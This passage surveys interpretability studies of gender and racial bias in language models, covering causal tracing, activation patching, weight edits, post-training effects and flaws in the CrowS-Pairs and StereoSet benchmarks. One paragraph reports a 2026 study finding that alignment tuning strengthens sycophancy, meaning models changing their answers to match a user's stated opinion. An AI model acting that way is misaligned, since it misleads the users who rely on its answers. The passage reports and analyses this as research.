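In the earlier *BiasEdit* study, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure to decide where to edit a model, tracing gender and race bias in GPT2-medium. At the group word, MLPs in the lower layers had much larger effects than attention, up to about layer 5 for gender and layer 10 for race. In the upper layers, the position just before the stereotyped word mattered more. But they measured the size of the preference without its sign, so a state that pushed the model towards the anti-stereotype could also count as contributing to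 bias.

Xu and colleagues then trained small networks to change the weights of selected MLPs. Tracing had pointed to MLPs in both lower and upper layers, but editing the lower ones damaged the models' language ability much more, especially in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Editing the last few layers worked best. In Llama-3-8B, editing the last two reduced the share of stereotyped choices about gender from 72.3% to 49.2%.

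After the edit, Llama preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one in 82.4% of cases, down from 95.8%, although the study describes the effect on language ability as little to none. A model that chose at random would also get a stereotype score of 50%, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the loss of language ability.

### Before and after post-training

Yahia and colleagues compared OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B before and after post-training. Each model's effects were in similar places in both versions. At any layer and position they examined, the share recovered changed by at most 0.17, or 0.06 in Qwen.

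Some of this similarity would appear even between two unrelated models, because the effect must move from the group word to the position before the stereotyped word, as it did from "nurse" to "that". The contributions of individual model parts are more informative because they vary greatly between model families. The table shows the share of the gender preference recovered at the group word, before and after post-training. The MLP and attention figures come from restoring the outputs of those parts in the first three or four layers.

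| Model | Whole state after first layer | MLP outputs | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Early MLPs matter far more than early attention in Llama, as Prakash and Lee found in larger Llama models. In Qwen, restoring either one is enough, while in OLMo restoring either has little effect. Post-training left these patterns almost unchanged, which is good evidence that it didn't create a new path for these stereotypes.

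The researchers also patched between models. They saved a state from the model before post-training and restored it in the corrupted run of the post-trained model, then did the reverse. At the group word in the first layer, the share recovered differed by at most 0.024 from patching within one model. They report similar curves for the other layers and conclude that post-training preserves the representation of bias.

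This test was easier to pass in Qwen than in Llama. The weights of the two Qwen versions are nearly identical, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.9999, so their states should be interchangeable whatever they represent. The similarity for Llama is 0.987. The comparison also requires the right pair of checkpoints. The weights of the OLMo assistant had a similarity of about zero to those of the released raw model, because its post-training had started from a different checkpoint. Comparing the two released models would have confused a difference between training runs with an effect of post-training. Yahia and colleagues noticed this and used the checkpoint where post-training had started.

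Post-training changed the strength of the preferences a little more than their location. In OLMo, the preference for stereotyped sentences about professions rose by 14%, from 0.198 to 0.226. But adding noise to the profession removed 0.101 of the preference before post-training and 0.105 after, so most of the increase didn't depend on which profession the sentence was about.

Larger changes appear when models write their own texts. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 7B describe invented workers in 15 occupations. After the first, second and third steps of post-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3, 2.8 and 3.1 times those of the raw model. If the raw model had described women half the time, the final model would have done so 76% of the time. The text used in the first step contained only 7.7% more female than male words, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too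 little to explain the shift. Some of the shift may come from the prompts, since the raw model continued a first-person description while the post-trained models followed an instruction. But the post-trained models all received the same prompt, and the odds still rose with each step. Thaler and colleagues also found more women in the texts of post-trained models, again using different prompts for them than for the raw models, while the stereotypical differences between occupations remained.

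These results are compatible with stable pathways, because post-training may make "she" more likely for every occupation without changing which occupations the model associates most strongly with women. Yahia and colleagues go further and argue that effective debiasing requires intervening during pre-training. They didn't test such an intervention, and most of the data recipes they compared made little difference. The hiring edits by Karvonen and Marks suggest that a stereotype that forms early can still be removed later.

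### "Black" as a race and as a color

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) give evidence that post-training does change how a model represents race. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. With explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed that "black" is related to, for example, a revolver. With implicit prompts, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

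Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would be neutral).

Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model reads "black" as a color in these prompts, so the safeguards it has learned for questions about race don't take effect. To test this, they took the activations at "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and patched them into a question that asks whether a masked word refers to race or color. Their score is

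race-blind score = average rise in P("color") − average rise in P("race")

They used the smaller Llama 3 8B for this experiment.

| Source of the activations | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The aligned model treats the ambiguous words just like colors and very differently from names. The raw model scores near zero for the ambiguous words, but also for names, which clearly indicate race, and for words described as colors. It is more likely that the raw model was bad at answering the question than that it represents both race and color, as Sun and colleagues conclude. If so, the experiment can't show that alignment removed a representation of race.

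When the prompts used names instead of "black" and "white", the aligned 70B model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time. Its strong associations with "black" may therefore be partly about the color, since many revolvers are black and darkness often stands for something bad. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging what a user sees, but meeting it doesn't show that the model relied on a stereotype about Black people.

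They also made the aligned 8B model treat "black" and "white" as racial terms by replacing the activations at those words with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18, as expected for a patch at the words themselves.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" led to statements about race. Training only layers 1 to 20 reduced implicit bias to 42.3% and cut biased answers to explicit prompts from 61.1% to 11.5%. Training only layers 21 to 32 reduced implicit bias to 58.7%. These results fit the idea that recognizing race helps a model avoid bias, but the examples also taught the model directly how to write about racial inequality.

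The starting value of 61.1% is a problem for the proposed mechanism, which requires effective safeguards. The aligned 8B model seems to lack them, since it often gave biased answers even when the prompt was explicit. The 70B model apparently has them, but the patching and interventions used only the 8B model. Inside the 70B model, Sun and colleagues only had the model describe its own activations at "black" and "white", which can't show whether its safeguards depend on those activations.

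### Whether the two findings conflict

| | Yahia and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined internally | three pairs, 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (patching) and 70 billion (descriptions of activations) |
| Text | complete sentences about a named group | word-matching tasks with ambiguous words |
| Measure of bias | relative probability of two sentences | the answer the model gives |
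| Effect of post-training | similar locations, small changes in strength | "black" read as a color, more biased matches |

The measurements are compatible, because a model could keep every association it learned in pre-training and still learn to use different ones when it answers a request. Yahia and colleagues scored sentences without giving the model a request, so they would probably miss such a change. They also didn't study ambiguous words. For names, which aren't ambiguous, Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model clearly represents race.

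The broader conclusions are harder to reconcile, because if post-training changes the meaning that early layers give to "black", it doesn't preserve every representation involved in racial bias. Patching the activations at "black" from the raw Llama 3 8B into the aligned model during the matching task could settle this by showing whether biased answers become less common. If the raw activations had the same effect as the aligned ones, the change would have to come from later parts of the model.

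Model size may matter too. The aligned 70B model gave far fewer biased answers to explicit prompts than the 8B model, and the models that Yahia and colleagues traced are much smaller than either. Post-training could give larger models safeguards that it doesn't give models with a billion parameters.

Post-training can also strengthen a representation. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined models that change their answers in response to irrelevant cues in the prompt, such as a user's opinion. Before alignment, models almost never did this, though they contained a weak version of the internal direction behind the behavior. Alignment made that direction three to five times as strong. This behavior isn't social bias, but the result shows that post-training can change the pathway for one behavior even if the pathway for another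 stays stable.

### Problems with the sentence pairs

Most of the results on training depend on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports considerable noise in both datasets, citing *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), in which Blodgett and colleagues examined the flaws of such benchmarks. In *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced that dataset, crowdworkers judged samples from both and confirmed 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples but only 62% of the StereoSet examples. Yahia and colleagues measured bias with a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, but their tracing relied entirely on StereoSet.

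The two datasets also change different parts of a sentence. One CrowS-Pairs example replaces "old people" with "young people" in a sentence about learning new tricks, while the example about Italy changes what is said about the group. A model that prefers "lazy" to "diligent" for every country would get a high score on examples like this without treating Italians differently from anyone else.

A test in *BiasEdit* suggests that StereoSet scores depend heavily on the exact words used. When the test replaced the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words with synonyms, the gender scores of the four unedited models fell from between 66% and 72% to between 45% and 53%. Some of the automatically chosen synonyms may have been awkward or wrong. But if a preference for "soft" over "determined" in a sentence about girls disappears with similar words, the original score may have reflected the words more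 than the stereotype.

These flaws affect comparisons between checkpoints less than the scores themselves, because every checkpoint is tested on the same sentences. They matter more for tracing. If many pairs don't express a stereotype, the curves before and after post-training may be similar partly because models still process ordinary word choices in the same way.

Yahia and colleagues also tried the BBQ questions, but the smaller OLMo models strongly preferred certain answer letters, even after post-training. This preference pushed their bias scores towards zero.

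## What the cases share and why they disagree

The table compares the main cases and adds one more. In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced pronoun preferences through GPT2-XL and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters.

| Study and model | Task | Counterfactual | Mediator | Output measure | Location of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
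| Vig and colleagues, GPT-2 | pronoun after an occupation | "nurse" becomes "man" | neurons at the occupation word | ratio of pronoun probabilities | layers 0–1 |
| Vig and colleagues, GPT-2 | whom a pronoun refers to | "she" becomes "he" | attention weights at the pronoun | ratio of two continuations | layers 4–5 of 12 |
| Prakash and Lee, Llama and Mistral | pronoun after an occupation | "doctor" becomes "nanny" | MLP outputs at the occupation word, attention outputs after it | which pronoun ranks first | MLPs in layers 1–5, attention up to layers 20–25, of 32 |
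| Cai and colleagues, GPT2-XL and GPT-J | pronoun after an occupation | noise on every word | MLP or attention outputs, ten layers at a time | gap between pronoun probabilities | early MLPs at the occupation word, late attention at the last word |
| Chandna and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama 2 | word after a nationality | "Afghan" becomes "Emirati" | connections between parts | probability of positive words | layers 2–6 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, 0–11 and 30–31 in Llama 2 |
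| Gamboa and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | group word in a stereotyped sentence | neuron at zero | MLP neurons | gap between two group words | last two of 32 layers |
| Marks and colleagues, Pythia-70M | occupation from a biography | feature at zero | sparse features | classifier's loss | 67 features in several parts of the model |
| Four-language study, Llama, Qwen and Gemma | questions about two people, stereotyped sentences | feature removed | single sparse features | change in bias score | little relation to layer |
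| Tripathy and Buckmann, Gemma 3 12B | loan approval | racial difference added up to 40 times | residual stream at the last position | changed decisions | layers 18–24 of 48 |
| Ahsan and colleagues, OLMo-7B | gender of an invented patient | "Male" from another sentence | MLP output at the disease name | probability of "Male" | layer 18 of 32 |
| Karvonen and Marks, Mistral and Gemma | interview decision | neutral value | race and gender directions | gap in interview rates | no search, edit at every layer |
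| Yahia and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B | stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentence | noise on the group word | whole states, MLP or attention outputs | difference in log-probability | first layers at the group word, later ones before the stereotyped word |

Rocchetti and Ferrara point out that such output measures have no common scale. Researchers can rank effects within a study, but they can't use the sizes to tell which model is more biased. The locations of the effects are easier to compare, and they range from the first layers to the last.

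### Early layers or late ones

Part of this disagreement arises because studies patch different positions. In "The nurse said that", early layers could associate "nurse" with women, attention in the middle layers could carry the association to "that", and late layers could turn it into "she". Studies would then correctly find the bias in early layers if they patched "nurse" and in late layers if they patched "that".

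Cai and colleagues examined both positions in the same models. They used the same noise procedure as Yahia and colleagues, but added noise to every word and restored the outputs of ten neighboring MLPs or attention layers at a time. MLPs mattered most in the bottom layers at the occupation word, and attention mattered most in the top layers at the last word. In GPT2-XL, some MLPs near the top also contributed.

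This supports the explanation, but the architecture guarantees part of the result. Any information about nurses has to start at "nurse" and end at the last position, whether or not it involves a stereotype. The experiment is more informative about which components matter in the early layers. In a follow-up, Cai and colleagues restored the whole state at the occupation word but held the MLP outputs at their values from the noisy run. Restoring a bottom layer then had almost no effect, so early states seem to act through the MLPs.

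They conclude that the bottom MLPs generate gender bias, but those MLPs might instead do something more general, such as turning a raw token into a representation that later layers can use. Repeating the test with a property unrelated to stereotypes, such as whether a noun is singular, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Stereotypes and facts

Models recall facts along a similar route. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They prevented the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a few neighboring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with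 the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about what is being asked before it receives the answer from the subject.

By then, the vector at the subject's last token represents much more than the name. When Geva and colleagues compared it with the stored word vectors, nearly half of the 50 best matches were words associated with the subject. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. If stereotypes work like facts, "female" would be one of the attributes that early MLPs add to "nurse".

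The factual experiments also suggest that stereotypes may be stored in the weights of attention heads, which the bias studies haven't ruled out. On average, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th among the words linked to the subject's vector, but first in the attention output, so attention was selecting the answer rather than just copying the strongest attribute. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some head directly linked the subject to the answer. A head could likewise turn "nurse" into "she". Patching the early MLPs would still reverse the pronoun even if the stereotype were in the head's weights, because the head would receive a different occupation.

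Which components matter most in the early layers may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention at the subject contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do. Yahia and colleagues likewise found, for stereotypes, that restoring early attention recovered most of the gender preference in Qwen2.5 1.5B but almost none in Llama 3.2 1B.

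Ahsan and colleagues' result for patients, in layer 18 of 32, fits this account better than a strictly early origin. A name like "multiple sclerosis" spans several tokens, and in the factual experiments the subject's vector kept gaining attributes well beyond the first few layers.

Other cases don't test the explanation. Gamboa and colleagues searched for neurons that affect the choice between "women" and "men" as the answer, so their prompts contained no group word from which attention could carry a stereotype. In the biography experiment, the classifier averaged over all positions, so information about gender didn't have to move between them. Vig and colleagues' attention experiment tested how the model links a pronoun to a person already mentioned, whereas Chintam and colleagues used occupation prompts. The middle-layer heads found in the first experiment are therefore compatible with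 the later heads found in the second.

The mortgage result fits less well, because steering at the last position worked best in the middle layers. But the steering was much stronger than any natural effect of a name, so it may not show where the model normally uses race.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that attention activations for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pronouns differed most in layers 0 and 8, and suggests that specific heads are disproportionately responsible for bias. But a large difference in activation alone doesn't show that a head affects the model's answer.

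### One prompt, four comparisons

The choice of counterfactual also determines which parts a study finds. Suppose that a model's preference for "he" over "she" is a simple sum:

logit difference = 0.5 + stereotype + stated gender

The 0.5 is a default preference for "he". The stereotype associated with "nurse" adds −2.5, and the one associated with "wrestler" adds +1.0. "Man" and "James" state a gender, and each adds +2.0. "The nurse said that" therefore has a logit difference of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.0. Suppose also that one part of the model carries the stereotype and another carries stated gender.

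| Change to the prompt | New logit difference | Total effect | Effect through the stereotype part | Effect through the stated-gender part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" becomes "man" | +2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| "nurse" becomes "wrestler" | +1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| noise on "nurse" | +0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| "nurse" becomes "nurse James" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The model is the same in every row, but the parts identified as important depend on the comparison. Comparing with "man" identifies both the stereotype part and the stated-gender part. Comparing with "wrestler" or with noise identifies only the stereotype part, and adding a name identifies only the stated-gender part.

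Real comparisons have further problems. Replacing "nurse" with "wrestler" changes the subject from hospital work to sport, so the comparison can also pick out parts of the model that represent those subjects. Adding "James" lengthens the prompt and shifts the later words. Comparing "nurse James" with "nurse Mary" can avoid this.

When noise covers the whole sentence, the model may no longer predict a pronoun. If noise halved GPT-2's probabilities of 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he", the gap that Cai and colleagues measure would fall from 19.3 to about 9.7 percentage points, although the ratio between the two probabilities would stay the same. Restoring a state that only made pronouns more likely would then look like restoring bias. Yahia and colleagues added noise only to the group word, which reduces this problem.

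More elaborate rewrites make the comparison harder to interpret. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest studying ideas about leadership by turning a leader who commands "his" team firmly into one who guides "their" team with understanding. The new sentence has a different pronoun, a gentler tone and more flexible policies. If patching between the two sentences has an effect, any of those changes could be the cause.

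### A path for bias or a path for gender

A model needs to represent gender to write "she" after "the woman", so a part that carries gender does not necessarily carry bias. In many of the cases, researchers found parts that carry gender. For example, the patches from "man" in GPT-2 and from "Male" in the medical study both used words that state a gender. Trinley and colleagues found that the directions for stereotypes and stated pronouns overlap, which suggests that the two share at least part of a route through the model.

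If they do, the biased step may be the one that turns "nurse" into "probably female". The model would then process the gender as if the prompt had stated it. An edit further along the path could remove the stereotype, but it might also stop the model from using gender where it should.

Comparing two counterfactuals would help find the biased step. If a part of the model has an effect both when "nurse" becomes "wrestler" and when "nurse Mary" becomes "nurse James", it probably carries gender in general. A part that has an effect only in the first comparison might carry the stereotype, or it could represent something else about the two jobs. Repeating the comparison with several occupations that share a stereotype would make the second explanation less likely.

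Shan and Mueller's experiments come closest to separating a stereotype from the group distinction. They reduced a racial stereotype while largely preserving the model's recognition of names, but barely changed the average gender bias. This is some evidence that a model can lose part of a stereotype without losing the distinction, but the evidence is weaker for gender, the subject of most of these studies.

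### Few parts or many

Researchers also disagree about whether bias is concentrated in a few parts of a model. "Concentrated" can mean that changing a few parts is sufficient to change the output, that those parts are necessary for the output, or that only they contain the information.

In a hypothetical model, 20 heads each add 0.1 logits in favor of "she" on the "nurse" prompt, for a total of 2. On a prompt about a man, one of these heads adds 2.5 in favor of "he". Copying that output into the "nurse" prompt changes the logit difference ("he" minus "she") from −2.0 to +0.6, so patching one head is sufficient to reverse the pronoun. Setting the same head to zero leaves the difference at −1.9, so the head isn't necessary for the model to prefer "she". A probe might be able to recover the gender from any of the 20 heads, in which case the information isn't confined to that one.

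Most claims in these cases that bias is concentrated in certain components rest on evidence that those components are sufficient to produce it. In GPT-2, patching ten of 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, restoring either the early MLPs or early attention recovered most of the gender preference, so probably neither is necessary.

Evidence that particular components are necessary is less common and varies between models. Removing 11 heads nearly destroyed pronoun copying in OLMo-2-1B but hardly affected it in Llama-3.1-8B. In D'Souza's test, zeroing the highest-ranked neurons barely changed the preference for stereotypes.

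The biography experiment provides the best evidence that a few parts of a model contained most of the information about gender. After Marks and colleagues removed 55 features, a classifier retrained on the same biased data made almost no use of gender. However, the experiment used a model with only 70 million parameters and a simple linear classifier, so it is weak evidence that the same would happen in larger models.

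### When other parts compensate

Removing a part may have little effect because later parts make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they calculated how much its own output added to the logit of the predicted word. They then replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell:

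fall in logit = the layer's own contribution − compensation by later layers

For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the layer's contribution, even though the damage could have spread. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that contributed 1 logit would appear to contribute only 0.3.

Two processes produced this compensation. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading word's score, lowered it less when attention raised it less. The model was trained without dropout, so the effect can't simply come from training with missing parts.

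McGrath and colleagues didn't study stereotypes, so the 70% can't be used to correct the bias results. Their finding does mean that a small effect from a single head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant. But researchers could use self-repair to explain away any failed prediction unless they check whether later heads contribute more after the patch. Compensation is usually incomplete, so single-part tests still give some information about which parts matter.

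Patching several parts together can reveal effects that compensation or duplication hides. In their June 2026 study, Yan and colleagues search for such sets with a learned mask, much like the one Chintam and colleagues used. Each head or neuron has a number m between 0 (unpatched) and 1 (fully patched), and the search adjusts all of them to minimize

1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ × sum of m + λ₂ × sum of m(1 − m)

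The first term gets smaller as the effect on the output grows, and the second penalizes large sets. The third is zero when every m is 0 or 1, so it discourages partial patches. The researchers gradually strengthen both penalties, then keep the parts with m above 0.5. In one test on heads in GPT2-medium, the search took 1.6 minutes, compared with 2.8 minutes for ranking heads individually and almost six hours for adding the best head at each step.

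Choosing attention heads by joint search instead of ranking them by individual effect made little difference in GPT2-small. With 20% of the heads, the effect on Winobias was 0.115 for the joint search and 0.111 for individual ranking. In Llama 3.2 1B, the joint search had a much larger effect, 1.007 against 0.358. But on Winogender, with 10% of Llama's heads, it reached only 0.366, against 0.450 for individual ranking.

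The search method can also change where bias appears to be located. In GPT2-medium, the joint search selected more neurons from the first layer, while individual ranking selected more from later layers. Both methods used the same model and prompts, so some disagreements between studies about whether bias is in early or late layers may come from how the researchers selected model components.

The joint search looks for the largest possible effect, which can far exceed the effect of changing the occupation word (the total effect), so the selected parts may not show how the model normally works. Yan and colleagues note that their method can also look for the smallest set of parts that reaches a chosen target. Setting that target to the total effect would tell us more about the model's normal behavior, especially if the same set also worked in the reverse direction.

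### Where to edit

Even if tracing correctly locates an effect, it may not show where to change the model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they added noise, restored the MLP outputs around a given layer, and measured how much this brought back the right answer. They then used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP, to make the model give a false answer.

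The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. ROME's developers had chosen layer 6 from average tracing results, but edits at that layer tended to work slightly less well for facts with larger tracing effects there.

ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

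They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong edit in one layer can override information from others. They think tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where a change works best, and they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing had also helped identify the subject's last token as a good position for edits. Their experiments covered short factual prompts in two older models, so stereotypes could behave differently.

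Cai and colleagues have the strongest evidence that tracing can help with bias. They changed the final weight matrix of MLPs in layers 3 to 8 so that occupation words would lead to equal probabilities for "he" and "she". Let K be the matrix's inputs at occupation words, V the outputs that would equalize the pronouns, P its inputs from ordinary text, and W₀ the old weights. The new weights W minimize

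‖WK − V‖² + ‖WP − W₀P‖²

The first term removes the pronoun gap, and the second keeps the response to other text the same. For comparison, two other edits apply the same procedure to the middle and top layers. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the pronouns' probabilities on the occupation prompts.

| Model | Original | Layers 3–8 | Middle layers | Top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
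| GPT-J | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama-7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

The early edit worked best in all three models and hardly affected their scores on general tests. In Llama-7B, it also lowered the combined probability of the two pronouns from 32.2% to 23.4%, which by itself narrows the gap between them. But the gap also shrank as a share of that combined probability, from 75% to 24%, so most of the narrowing did not come from the lower total.

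Cai and colleagues regard this as proof of their tracing results, but they designed the edit around the MLPs' response to the occupation word. By the top layers, attention has carried most of the information elsewhere, so changing that response there should have little effect, regardless of where the stereotype arose. The comparison doesn't test an edit to the top layers designed for the last position. Xu and colleagues had the most success editing the last layers of Llama-3-8B, possibly because their edit changed how the model processed the words just before its prediction.

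The type of edit also matters. When Prakash and Lee retrained early MLPs, LLaMA-3-8B's occupation score hardly changed. They may still have chosen the right layers, because their training didn't directly target the occupations, whereas Cai and colleagues' edit did. In GPT-2, retraining ten random heads improved Winobias results more than retraining the heads Chintam and colleagues had located. Choosing the right features clearly helped in the biography experiment, but Karvonen and Marks's successful hiring edit shows that locating a bias isn't always necessary to reduce it.

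A fairer test would follow Hase and colleagues and treat each occupation separately. If tracing found the largest effect at layer 4 for "nurse" and at layer 12 for "engineer", researchers could edit both words at both layers, using the same method, and check whether each edit worked better at the layer with the larger effect.
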